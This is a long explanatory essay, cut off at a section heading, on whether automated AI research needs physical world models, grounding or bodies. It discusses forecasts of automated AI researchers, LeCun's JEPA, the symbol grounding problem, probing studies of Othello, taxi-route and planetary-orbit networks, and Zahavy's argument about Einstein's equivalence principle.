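# Whether automating AI research requires world models

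## The argument that AI research needs no physical understanding

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work people now do to improve AI systems. Leading companies are openly pursuing this. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These systems would be language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Critics object that a language model has no grounded understanding of the physical world and no body with which to gain one. The usual reply is that AI research requires neither, because people do it in code, on computers, and read the results as numbers. Whether that reply works depends on a few definitions and on how AI researchers spend their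 time.

### The terms

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People use it to write prose, answer questions and produce code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. The typical agent in AI research is a language model that can use a computer to edit files, start programs and read their output.

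A world model is any internal model that predicts what will follow from an action in some environment. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The survey also notes that researchers use the term loosely, and it deliberately covers only robots. The general definition does not require the environment to be physical. For example, a program that predicts the position on a chessboard after each move has a world model of chess. A physical world model is one that covers objects, space, forces and bodies.

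Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they stand for, beyond their relations to other symbols. A dictionary connects the word "cup" to other words, such as "handle" and "drink", while someone who has held a cup can also connect the word to the object. Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes a robot's embodiment as a physical frame, sensors, actuators such as motors, and the computation that joins them. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that thought itself is embodied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) calls cognition embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain play a significant role in it.

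According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), animals first develop a grounded world model by interacting with their surroundings, and language attaches to it afterwards. Today's AI systems learn in the opposite order. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known critic of language models on similar grounds.

### One experiment, from idea to result

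A language model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps so that the model predicts text better, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Developers usually follow a learning-rate schedule that raises the rate briefly at the start and then lowers it along a curve to a tenth of its peak. They judge the finished model by its validation loss, a score for how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data.

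Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, proposed instead lowering the learning rate in a straight line to zero. They reasoned that a model needs large steps early in training to get away from its random starting point. Later, they argued, the main obstacle is noise in the individual steps, and a falling rate helps because the final parameters then average over more steps. From this they predicted that the advantage of going to zero should grow with the amount of training text per parameter, and that a straight line should beat a cosine curve that also ends at zero, because the cosine shrinks the last steps too soon.

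Next, Bergsma and colleagues had to implement the idea and make the comparison fair. The schedule is only a formula for the learning rate at each step, so most of the care went into the comparison. They looked for the best peak rate for each schedule separately, since a schedule can lose merely because its peak rate suits it badly, and they started the competing runs from the same random seed. Then they ran the experiment, training hundreds of models with between 111 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

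A model of 610 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained with the new schedule on 80 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter than when trained with a decay to a tenth on 200 tokens per parameter. The new schedule therefore saved 60 percent of the computing. Theory had correctly suggested that the new schedule would do better, but it could not have supplied this result. The researchers say their framework does not predict how much training text is needed before the new schedule becomes the better choice.

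Choosing what to try next is harder than it looks. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares three learning-rate schedules on a model of 0.1 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. All three ended at essentially the same validation loss. But the schedules, as plotted in the report, all stop at a tenth of the peak rate, so the comparison tested the shape of the decline and can't show whether decaying to zero helps. The developers then tested whether using better text in the last tenth of training would combine well with the falling rate. With the cosine schedule, the better text made scores slightly worse. They guessed that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new material, and planned further experiments to check.

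This cycle of proposing a change, implementing it in code, running it, measuring the result and deciding what to try next is the research loop. The change itself is an intervention: one concrete alteration to a training or inference setup (inference being the use of a finished model) whose effect an experiment measures. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, write the loop down formally. A task fixes a model, a training budget and a reference recipe with validation loss *b*. At step *t* a proposer, itself a language model, reads the task and the history of everything tried so far, and writes a proposal. A second language model, the builder, turns the proposal into working code. The training run returns a validation loss *ℓₜ*, and the gain is

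*g* = *b* − *ℓₜ*

so that a positive *g* means an improvement on the reference. The proposal and its result join the history, and the next step begins. Everything that passes from one stage to the next is text, code or a number.

Agents already run this loop by themselves, at least under well-defined conditions. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a trial in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. The agent had one file to edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each run. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. When Karpathy applied the same 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11 percent faster.

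### Aschenbrenner's and Clark's statements

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI doesn't have to automate everything, only AI research, and that for this "we don't need robotics". He was answering the objection that advanced AI may not transform much because robotics lags behind and biology needs laboratory work and human trials. He wrote that researchers and engineers at the leading laboratories can do their jobs "fully virtually", and he called the work fairly straightforward: read the literature and think of new questions or ideas, implement experiments to test them, interpret the results, and repeat.

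He argued that past breakthroughs support this. One was normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network. Another was the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, giving *f(x)* + *x* instead of *f(x)*. Both take very little code. This is good evidence that important ideas can be easy to implement, but weaker evidence that they are easy to find, because a one-line change may be one of thousands of equally short changes, most of them useless.

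In 2024, Aschenbrenner also used simple extrapolation to forecast that AI systems could match or surpass the best human researchers by the end of 2027. In a slower scenario, they would automate more than 90 percent of the work in 2027 or 2028, and progress would reach ten times its earlier pace in 2028 or 2029. He expected limited computing power for experiments to be the main constraint.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, restated the view in May 2026 in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter Import AI. He starts by observing that AI systems are software, and that they have become very good at writing the code software is made of. He says the field advances mostly by scaling up some part of a working system, seeing what breaks, finding the engineering fix, and scaling again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come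 along only occasionally.

Clark estimated about a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement, and a 30 percent chance for 2027. He gave the lower figure for 2027 because he believed that research needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, which he had not yet seen AI systems show in a transformative way. He was more confident about engineering, perhaps all of which he thought AI could already automate. Other insiders, including chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have since signed a statement, reprinted in Import AI, that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They were asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of that work.

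### The argument step by step

Neither author sets the reasoning out as a formal argument, but it has a definite structure:

1. AI research consists of the steps of the research loop.
2. A researcher can carry out each of those steps through a computer.
3. Work that people do through a computer, with results they can measure, requires no physical world model and no body.
4. What language models lack is a physical world model and a body.
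5. So this lack does not stop language models from automating AI research.

The conclusion removes only one obstacle, and there may be others, such as the shortage of creativity that worried Clark. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants disagreed sharply about how far automation will go. The lack of a body is not on their list of possible bottlenecks, which consists of tasks that resist automation, missing data for particular real-world jobs, and computing power.

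Toner and colleagues cite a small study of AI researchers and engineers that sorts their work into six kinds: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The loop fits this list closely. It leaves out only the last two, which people also do at a screen. The loop describes the work of a whole company less well. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better hardware as part of AI research and development, and they point out that somebody must also raise money, hire staff and manage the machines.

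Premises 1 and 2 are therefore true of software research but do not cover chip factories. Covering software is enough for some purposes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software alone could make AI progress self-reinforcing while the stock of hardware stays constant. Sceptics expect hardware research or production to hold progress back. Their objection concerns the speed of progress after automation and is not a reason to think that an automated researcher would need a body.

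The second premise does not establish the third. Even if a researcher can do a task through a computer, there may be no way to measure how well it went. Validation loss is a clean measure, but no such score exists for the worth of a research programme or a new benchmark, and Toner and colleagues assign both kinds of work to research scientists. The argument is strongest for experiments like the one on learning rates. Extending it to the whole job would take a separate argument that judging a research direction needs no physical understanding either, which may well be true.

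A critic can also object to the third premise on the grounds that learning to do research may require a body even if doing it does not. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* presents early abilities to predict and control one's surroundings as the scaffold for later ones, including reasoning, planning and imagination. On this view, a human researcher at a keyboard is drawing on a childhood spent handling objects. If this held for every possible mind, a system without that history would lack the reasoning that research needs, even if the research were entirely digital. But the evidence for this view comes from living organisms, and it shows one route to reasoning without ruling out others.

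### From "no physical world model" to "no world model"

The word "physical" in premise 3 is important and easy to drop. Even if AI research needs no physical world model, it may still need a world model of another kind, and research on a limited budget does need one.

Take a researcher with a hundred ideas for changing a training recipe and enough computing for ten runs. Knowing how cups fall will not help her choose. Knowing what a given change is likely to do to the validation loss will, and that knowledge is a prediction of what follows from an action. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, make the parallel exact. The intervention plays the part of the action, and the measured outcome is its consequence. The environment is the experimental setup: the reference model, the data, the budget and the method of evaluation. They write the prediction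 as

*ĝ* = *M*(*E*, *a*, *H*)

where *E* is the environment, *a* the intervention, *H* the record of past experiments and *ĝ* the predicted gain. A model *M* that does this is a research world model. It has the same form as the robot's model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, but no object, force or body need appear in it.

Such a model is not strictly necessary. If experiments took no time or computing power, a system could try every change and keep the ones that worked. Older methods of automated machine learning partly resemble this approach. According to Kahn, they tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to decide what to try. But experiments do take time and computing power. Lin and colleagues report that training even a small model, with 486 million parameters, on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on a B200, a recent Nvidia chip. A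 researcher also cannot simply memorise which changes are good. Wang and colleagues give the example of a new learning-rate schedule, which may help one model and harm another. Lin and colleagues conclude that deciding what to try remains a bottleneck for research agents, even though they can already implement and run complex experiments.

Premise 4 has the same ambiguity. The argument answers the critics only if they mean just that language models know too little about objects and forces. If they mean that the models are poor at predicting the consequences of actions in general, a system could need no body and still fail at research because it lacks a world model of research. Clark, unlike the critics, credits language models with "general world modeling capabilities" and counts these, along with better coding, among the reasons they already speed up science.

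Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to need strong intuitions about experiments, because computing power will be scarce and good judgement avoids unnecessary runs. In his essay, a senior researcher turns down an intern's proposals because he can already predict their results. Aschenbrenner also expects the systems to acquire superhuman intuitions of this kind by reading the whole literature, learning from every experiment in the laboratory, and training to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. He suggests that one of their early projects might be to develop a science of predicting, from the first 1 percent of a large training run, whether the experiment will succeed.

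## What critics say language models lack

Critics say that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions, that their symbols lack grounding, and that they have no body. People often conflate these criticisms, but a system can have one of these problems without having another. The distinction matters for automated research because an agent that can't predict the results of its actions will choose experiments badly, while an agent without a body may be at no disadvantage.

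### Prediction, grounding and bodies

In April 2026, LeCun told an audience that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He added that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. This second claim is much broader, since it covers a coding agent that deletes the wrong file as well as a robot that knocks over a cup.

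The criticism that language models lack grounding goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, instead of having only a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese characters.

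Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that people outside the room believe they are having a perfect Chinese conversation. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle was criticising both symbolic AI (programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules) and neural networks, while Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI and believed the problem could be solved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution, in which sensory representations ground a basic set of symbols and the others get their meaning from combinations of these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a description.

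Later writers apply Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models because they learn from text, although they are neural networks, which were not his original target. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that many words get their meaning from our experience of the world, and that text by itself is as ungrounded as any other string of symbols.

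The criticism that language models lack bodies comes from a tradition in philosophy, psychology and robotics. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, argue from this tradition that language models can be only one component of a truly intelligent agent. They cite a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein with pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten could control the carousel and the other could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. The passive kitten also had a body, but it lacked control over what it saw, and a program can have that kind of control.

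Paolo and colleagues define embodiment broadly, to include anything that perceives its environment, acts on it, learns from it and adapts. Their example is an intelligent router in a telephone or data network. An AI agent that learned continually from its own experiments would also be embodied under this definition. Their main complaint about language models is therefore that the models are static, because their training ends before people start using them.

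Some systems meet one of the three demands and fail another. A chess program predicts the position after any move, but it has no body, and its symbol for a knight connects only to other symbols. An image classifier on a server connects the label "cat" to pictures of cats, which is roughly the kind of link Harnad wanted, but it doesn't predict the effects of actions. A simple robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits a wall has a body but no predictive model.

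Some members of the embodiment tradition think intelligence needs only perception and action. Rodney Brooks, who built walking robots that moved like insects, held this view. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, report that he regarded internal models as mere optimisations, whereas LeCun considers them essential. The critics therefore disagree about what language models lack, and an answer to one may not satisfy the others.

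### LeCun's world model and planner

LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and a senior Google executive, go through LeCun's alternative in detail. His world model *W* has the standard form, which predicts the next state *s* from the present one and an action *a*:

*ŝₜ₊₁* = *W*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

The system can feed the predicted state back in with a second action, then a third, to predict where a whole sequence of actions would lead. To plan, it searches for the sequence whose predicted end state comes closest to a given goal. A robot that has to put a cup on a shelf would try many arm movements in the model, reject the ones that end with the cup on the floor, and only then move its arm. LeCun thinks people plan this way when they face an unfamiliar situation.

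He distinguishes this from a model that predicts only how the world will develop by itself. Astronomers, for example, can predict where a planet will be but cannot move it. He calls a model causal if it includes the action, and says a scientist could use such a model to run a virtual experiment before the real one. A research world model would do this for machine learning.

According to LeCun, a pure language model does not plan in this way, because it produces one word after another without searching over outcomes. He concedes that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. He wants the search to happen in an abstract representation rather than in words. He also complains that developers have to train a language model for every situation it may encounter. Experts can supply answers to common questions,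 but he says there will always be many unusual ones on which a system that seemed very smart looks stupid.

The concession about search matters more for AI research than for most other work. Karpathy's agent also generated candidates and selected the best in its 700 experiments. It selected them by real measurement, which is more reliable than a second network's estimate.

### Why LeCun thinks text is not enough

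LeCun's best-known argument is about the amount of data. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Volume alone is a weak measure, since consecutive video frames are almost identical and text records what people found worth writing down. The comparison is more convincing as a point about content, because people rarely write down things like how a cup feels as it begins to slip.

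His more technical reason is that the method that works for text fails for video. A language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but it can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which might mean a list of 100,000 numbers. There are far too many possible video frames for such a list. Even a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ different forms, a number with more than 470,000 digits. Most of the detail in the next frame is also unpredictable from the previous ones. LeCun says that researchers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating these like words, but that this doesn't work very well.

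His answer is to stop predicting the details. He compares this to the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, applies the same idea to neural networks. One network, the encoder, turns the input into an abstract representation. A second network, the predictor, tries to predict the representation of what comes next. If *x* is the present frame and *y* a later one, training reduces the distance between

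*P*(*E*(*x*)) and *E*(*y*)

where *E* is the encoder and *P* the predictor. The system never has to reproduce the pixels of *y*, so the encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable, such as the movement of individual leaves on a tree. The main difficulty is what LeCun calls collapse. If the encoder gives the same output for every input, prediction becomes perfect and useless. Training therefore also has to make the encoder keep as much information about the input as possible.

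A version of this design has controlled real robots. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of the June 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a model developed by Meta, LeCun's employer at the time. The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. The researchers then trained it to account for actions, using less than 62 hours of robot video. By planning towards a picture of the goal, the model could direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, although the researchers had collected no training data there.

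Picking and placing is a modest task, but this is good evidence that a JEPA can support physical planning. It also counts against the strongest form of the objection about bodies, because nearly all the training consisted of watching. It can't show that language models are unable to learn something similar, or that they would need to learn it to do work in code. LeCun himself makes an exception for coding and mathematics.

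Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the company World Labs, makes the related criticism that language models lack spatial intelligence, an understanding of three-dimensional space. She wants world models that can generate consistent 3D scenes, take in images and actions as well as text, and predict how a scene changes when someone acts in it. LeCun would leave out scene generation, so these two leading advocates of world models are building rather different things.

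The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has complained that the term "world model" is vague, and researchers who run experiments on the subject have the same problem with it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) call the notion "context-dependent or vaguely defined" in *From Kepler to Newton*. They go further than LeCun's definition by requiring a model to capture the mechanism that produces the data as well as predict accurately. Much of the disagreement over the evidence comes from this difference in definitions.

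### Board games and taxi routes

Experimenters have mostly tested small networks on small artificial worlds, where they know the true state at every moment. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network of the same type as GPT on 20 million random games of the board game Othello, each written as a list of the squares where players put their discs. The network never saw the board or the rules. After training, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, against 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 percent when the training data left out all games that began with one particular move of the four possible.

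Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares, while probes of an untrained network were wrong on about 26 percent. To find out whether the network used this internal board, they altered its activity so that one disc appeared to change colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the activity had been left alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

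Later researchers strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each square more simply than Li and colleagues had thought, as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reported more direct evidence that they recover the board's layout.

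Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, objected that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. They imagined a version of the game Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random ignores the board, yet more than 99 percent of its moves are legal, because columns are rarely full. They proposed a harder test. If two different sequences lead to the same state, a model that has recovered the world should allow the same continuations after both.

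Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns between a starting point and a destination, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. They did very well by the usual measures, with almost every turn legal and 97 percent of the shortest-path network's routes the shortest possible. On the harder test, that network scored 0.10 out of 1, and the random-walk network scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. The networks also handled detours poorly. Replacing 1 percent of turns with a random legal turn cut the shortest-path network's valid routes from 99 to 69 percent.

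For two years this was a standard example of a language model without a world model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have now found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. For 89 percent of the legal moves they tested, they could also identify which intersection came next. The network uses this map. When they edited its activity to place the taxi at another intersection, next to the destination, it usually made the right move from there. The network also has a compass-like signal for the direction of the destination. Removing that signal left its moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

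Beckmann and colleagues found that the network sometimes represents the wrong position, which helps explain why the reconstructed map looked so bad. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form, so a weak signal for the true position can activate the wrong one. This happens mostly on long trips with the destination still far away, a situation that makes up 0.1 percent of the training data and 5.4 percent of the test. When they artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the score on the harder test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement was only partial, so the explanation probably doesn't cover every failure.

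The new analysis does not overturn the criticism of the other networks. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 percent of intersections. So Vafa and colleagues were right about that network but wrong about the one trained on random walks, and the difference seems to come mainly from the training data. A taxi that wanders at random uses many more combinations of streets than one that always takes the best route. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games did not. Most human text is closer to the championship games, because people write with a purpose, and this may be a reason to expect patchy world models from text alone.

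Beckmann and colleagues also tested something close to LeCun's idea of predicting in representation space. They compared two small networks, one of which was also trained to predict its next internal state. That network encoded the streets better, with 95 percent of next intersections correct against 82 percent for the other, but it was only slightly better at handling detours, succeeding 78.5 percent of the time against 77.5.

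### Planetary orbits

A taxi's turns are actions, so these experiments do bear on LeCun's charge. Planets add physics but remove the actions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (*R*² is the share of variation that the predictions account for, with 1 as the maximum). The question was whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to their masses and falls with the square of the distance:

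*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues gave it a little further training in predicting forces. They reasoned that if it had, it should learn this quickly and correctly. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method given the true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

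Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. This is weak evidence about language models, because the instructions didn't mention that the numbers were forces and all three models are now well over a year old.

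Liu and colleagues traced the failure of the orbit network to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started with no information about which positions were close together. It never fully learned this, and without a measure of distance it could not learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned the shape of each ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Forces appeared clearly only when they limited the network's input to the last two positions. A probe could then read the force from its internal activity with an *R*² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when the input was 100 positions.

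The two studies together show that the same type of network can learn Newton's mechanics or miss it, depending on how researchers present the data. This counts against both the expectation that the right world model will emerge automatically and the claim that such networks cannot have one. However, the network that saw 100 positions and learned ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that learned forces, so ellipses are the better model if the task is only to predict orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that learning forces would help in situations unlike the training data.

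### An argument for grounding without a body

All these experiments concern prediction. Ma and Narayanan take up the other two charges and argue that critics are right about grounding and wrong about bodies. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Grounding, in their definition, gives symbols consistent, causal values based on things that exist outside the symbols themselves. Their argument runs as follows:

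1. Intelligence consists of four abilities: motivation, prediction, understanding of causes, and learning from experience.
2. Motivation requires a system to rank some states above others. Symbols alone provide no ranking, so it has to come from something outside them. This requires grounding but no body.
3. Prediction requires neither. Language models already predict text extremely well from its statistics.
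4. Understanding causes requires a system to act and observe what changes, in an environment with consistent rules. The environment can be digital.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, which again means grounding, and a way to improve. Programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error had both and no body.
6. So intelligence requires grounding and does not require embodiment.

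The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Ma and Narayanan collected five established definitions of intelligence and argued that a system with the four abilities would satisfy each of them, which makes the abilities sufficient for intelligence. To show that grounding is necessary, they must also show that intelligence requires the abilities that depend on grounding, for which they rely mainly on their own definition. A defender of embodiment could reply that the list of abilities leaves out whatever the body contributes.

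The fourth premise is stronger because it separates having limbs from acting and seeing the result, which the kitten experiment seems to show is important. It also brings Ma and Narayanan close to Paolo and colleagues, since both groups think a system must interact with its environment and learn from it. Paolo and colleagues call an intelligent router embodied, while Ma and Narayanan would call it a grounded digital agent, so they disagree partly about what "embodied" means.

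Ma and Narayanan concede two points to the other side. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, since a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, but they deny that intelligence requires such intuition, because an agent in a digital environment can achieve its goals without it. Neither point matters much for automated AI research, because its digital environment already exists in the ordinary computers on which people do the work.

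### Does running code count as grounding?

Ma and Narayanan's example of a bodiless intelligence is a language model that browses the internet, writes and runs code, and builds its own tools. They say such tools ground a language model. Their definition supports this claim, at least for some words. Suppose an agent sets the learning rate of a training run to 0.001. The words "learning rate" now refer to a number that controls a real process. The link is causal because changing the number changes the course of training, and consistent because the same code behaves in nearly the same way each time. The agent can discover both facts by itself.

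An agent that wrongly believes its code is correct can discover the mistake without a human telling it, because whether a program crashes does not depend on anyone's interpretation. A sceptic could object that the agent reads the results as text, so they are no different from more entries in the Chinese dictionary. But people wrote the dictionary, and its definitions depend on how they use words. Feedback from running code therefore provides much of what Harnad was asking for. However, he also wanted the basic symbols to rest on sensory representations that are not themselves symbols, and an error message is a string of symbols.

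The grounding an agent gets from running code is also limited to what happens inside the computer, so it can't teach the agent what a cup is. A bigger problem for AI research is that it can't fully ground the word "better". A validation loss of 2.9 is a fact about a model and a set of test documents, but people chose those documents because they thought a low loss on them would indicate a useful model. If they were wrong, the agent's measurements would be grounded but would still mislead it.

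Running code also doesn't answer LeCun's complaint that agents cannot predict what an action will do. It shows an agent the result only after the agent has spent resources on the action. An agent could have excellent access to results and still learn nothing from them about the next experiment.

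## Whether ideas in machine learning depend on physical experience

An agent can find out whether an idea works by running code, but it needs to have the idea first. Some critics think the most original ideas start from physical experience, even in subjects where all the later work is symbolic. If that were true of machine learning, the third premise of the argument would fail, because research that people do at a computer would still depend on a body for its most original ideas.

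The most detailed argument of this kind is about physics. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, even with all the knowledge available to Einstein. Zahavy is a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so he is not generally sceptical of AI in science.

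### Induction, deduction and abduction

Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, an intuitive jump leads up from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and deduction leads from the axioms to statements that can be tested against experience. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) explains that Einstein believed no logical path leads from experience to the axioms.

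Zahavy describes the jump using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Each kind connects a general rule, a particular case and a result. In machine learning, the rule might be that training fails when the learning rate is above some limit. The case would then be that this run's learning rate is above the limit, and the result would be that this run failed.

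- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Someone who knows the limit and the learning rate can predict the failure. This is the only kind of reasoning that guarantees a true conclusion from true premises.
- Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. Someone who has seen many runs fail at high learning rates can infer that there is a limit.
- Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case, or to a new rule that would explain a surprising result. Someone who sees a run fail can guess that the learning rate was too high.

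Researchers use abduction whenever they debug a program, and language models can do this too. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that they can choose the most plausible explanation from a set of known candidates, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. He denies that they can perform "manipulative abduction", in which a thinker experiments with a mental model and finds an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

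### Einstein's falling observer

When Einstein began to extend relativity to gravity in 1907, Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had tried to explain with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. Zahavy points out that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have found almost no error to reduce, and so no reason to rethink space and time.

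Zahavy then considers the idea that discovery is a form of data compression, the search for the shortest description of what people have observed. He argues that Einstein had no suitable data to compress, because the best evidence for general relativity, such as the bending of starlight by the Sun, came after the theory. He also suspects that a system looking for short descriptions would have added Vulcan to Newton's theory, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

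Deduction can't supply axioms either, since it has to start from them. But Zahavy thinks deduction could do most of the reasoning that follows from them. He finds it plausible that a modern language model could derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. Such a model might also avoid the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed Einstein by two years.

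That leaves the assumptions themselves, above all the equivalence principle. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate. The physicist cannot tell this apart from standing on Earth without looking outside the box, and Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically equivalent.

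The principle explains something that Newton's theory leaves as a coincidence. For a falling body, Newton's theory gives

*mᵢa* = *m*_g *g*

where *mᵢ* is inertial mass, which measures how hard the body is to accelerate, *m*_g is gravitational mass, which measures how strongly gravity pulls on it, *a* is its acceleration and *g* is the strength of gravity. All bodies fall alike only if the two masses are equal. Experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion.

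Zahavy concludes that Einstein reached his axiom by simulating a bodily experience, and that AI systems will need something similar. He proposes using simulated worlds rather than robots. A system could intervene in these worlds, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens. He therefore prefers interactive models such as DeepMind's Genie to video generators, which only continue a scene.

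The history shows how Einstein reached the equivalence principle, but it doesn't show that there was no other way. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was already published, and a reader with no body could have asked why two quantities with different definitions always agree. Zahavy is more convincing about the missing error signal. A system that only tries to reduce its errors would not ask about a coincidence that causes none. That problem lies in the system's objective, and a body would not obviously fix it.

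In a later post about the paper, Zahavy wrote that improving current methods would probably lead to many discoveries, and that he might be wrong about what scaling them can achieve.

### Replies from the history of science

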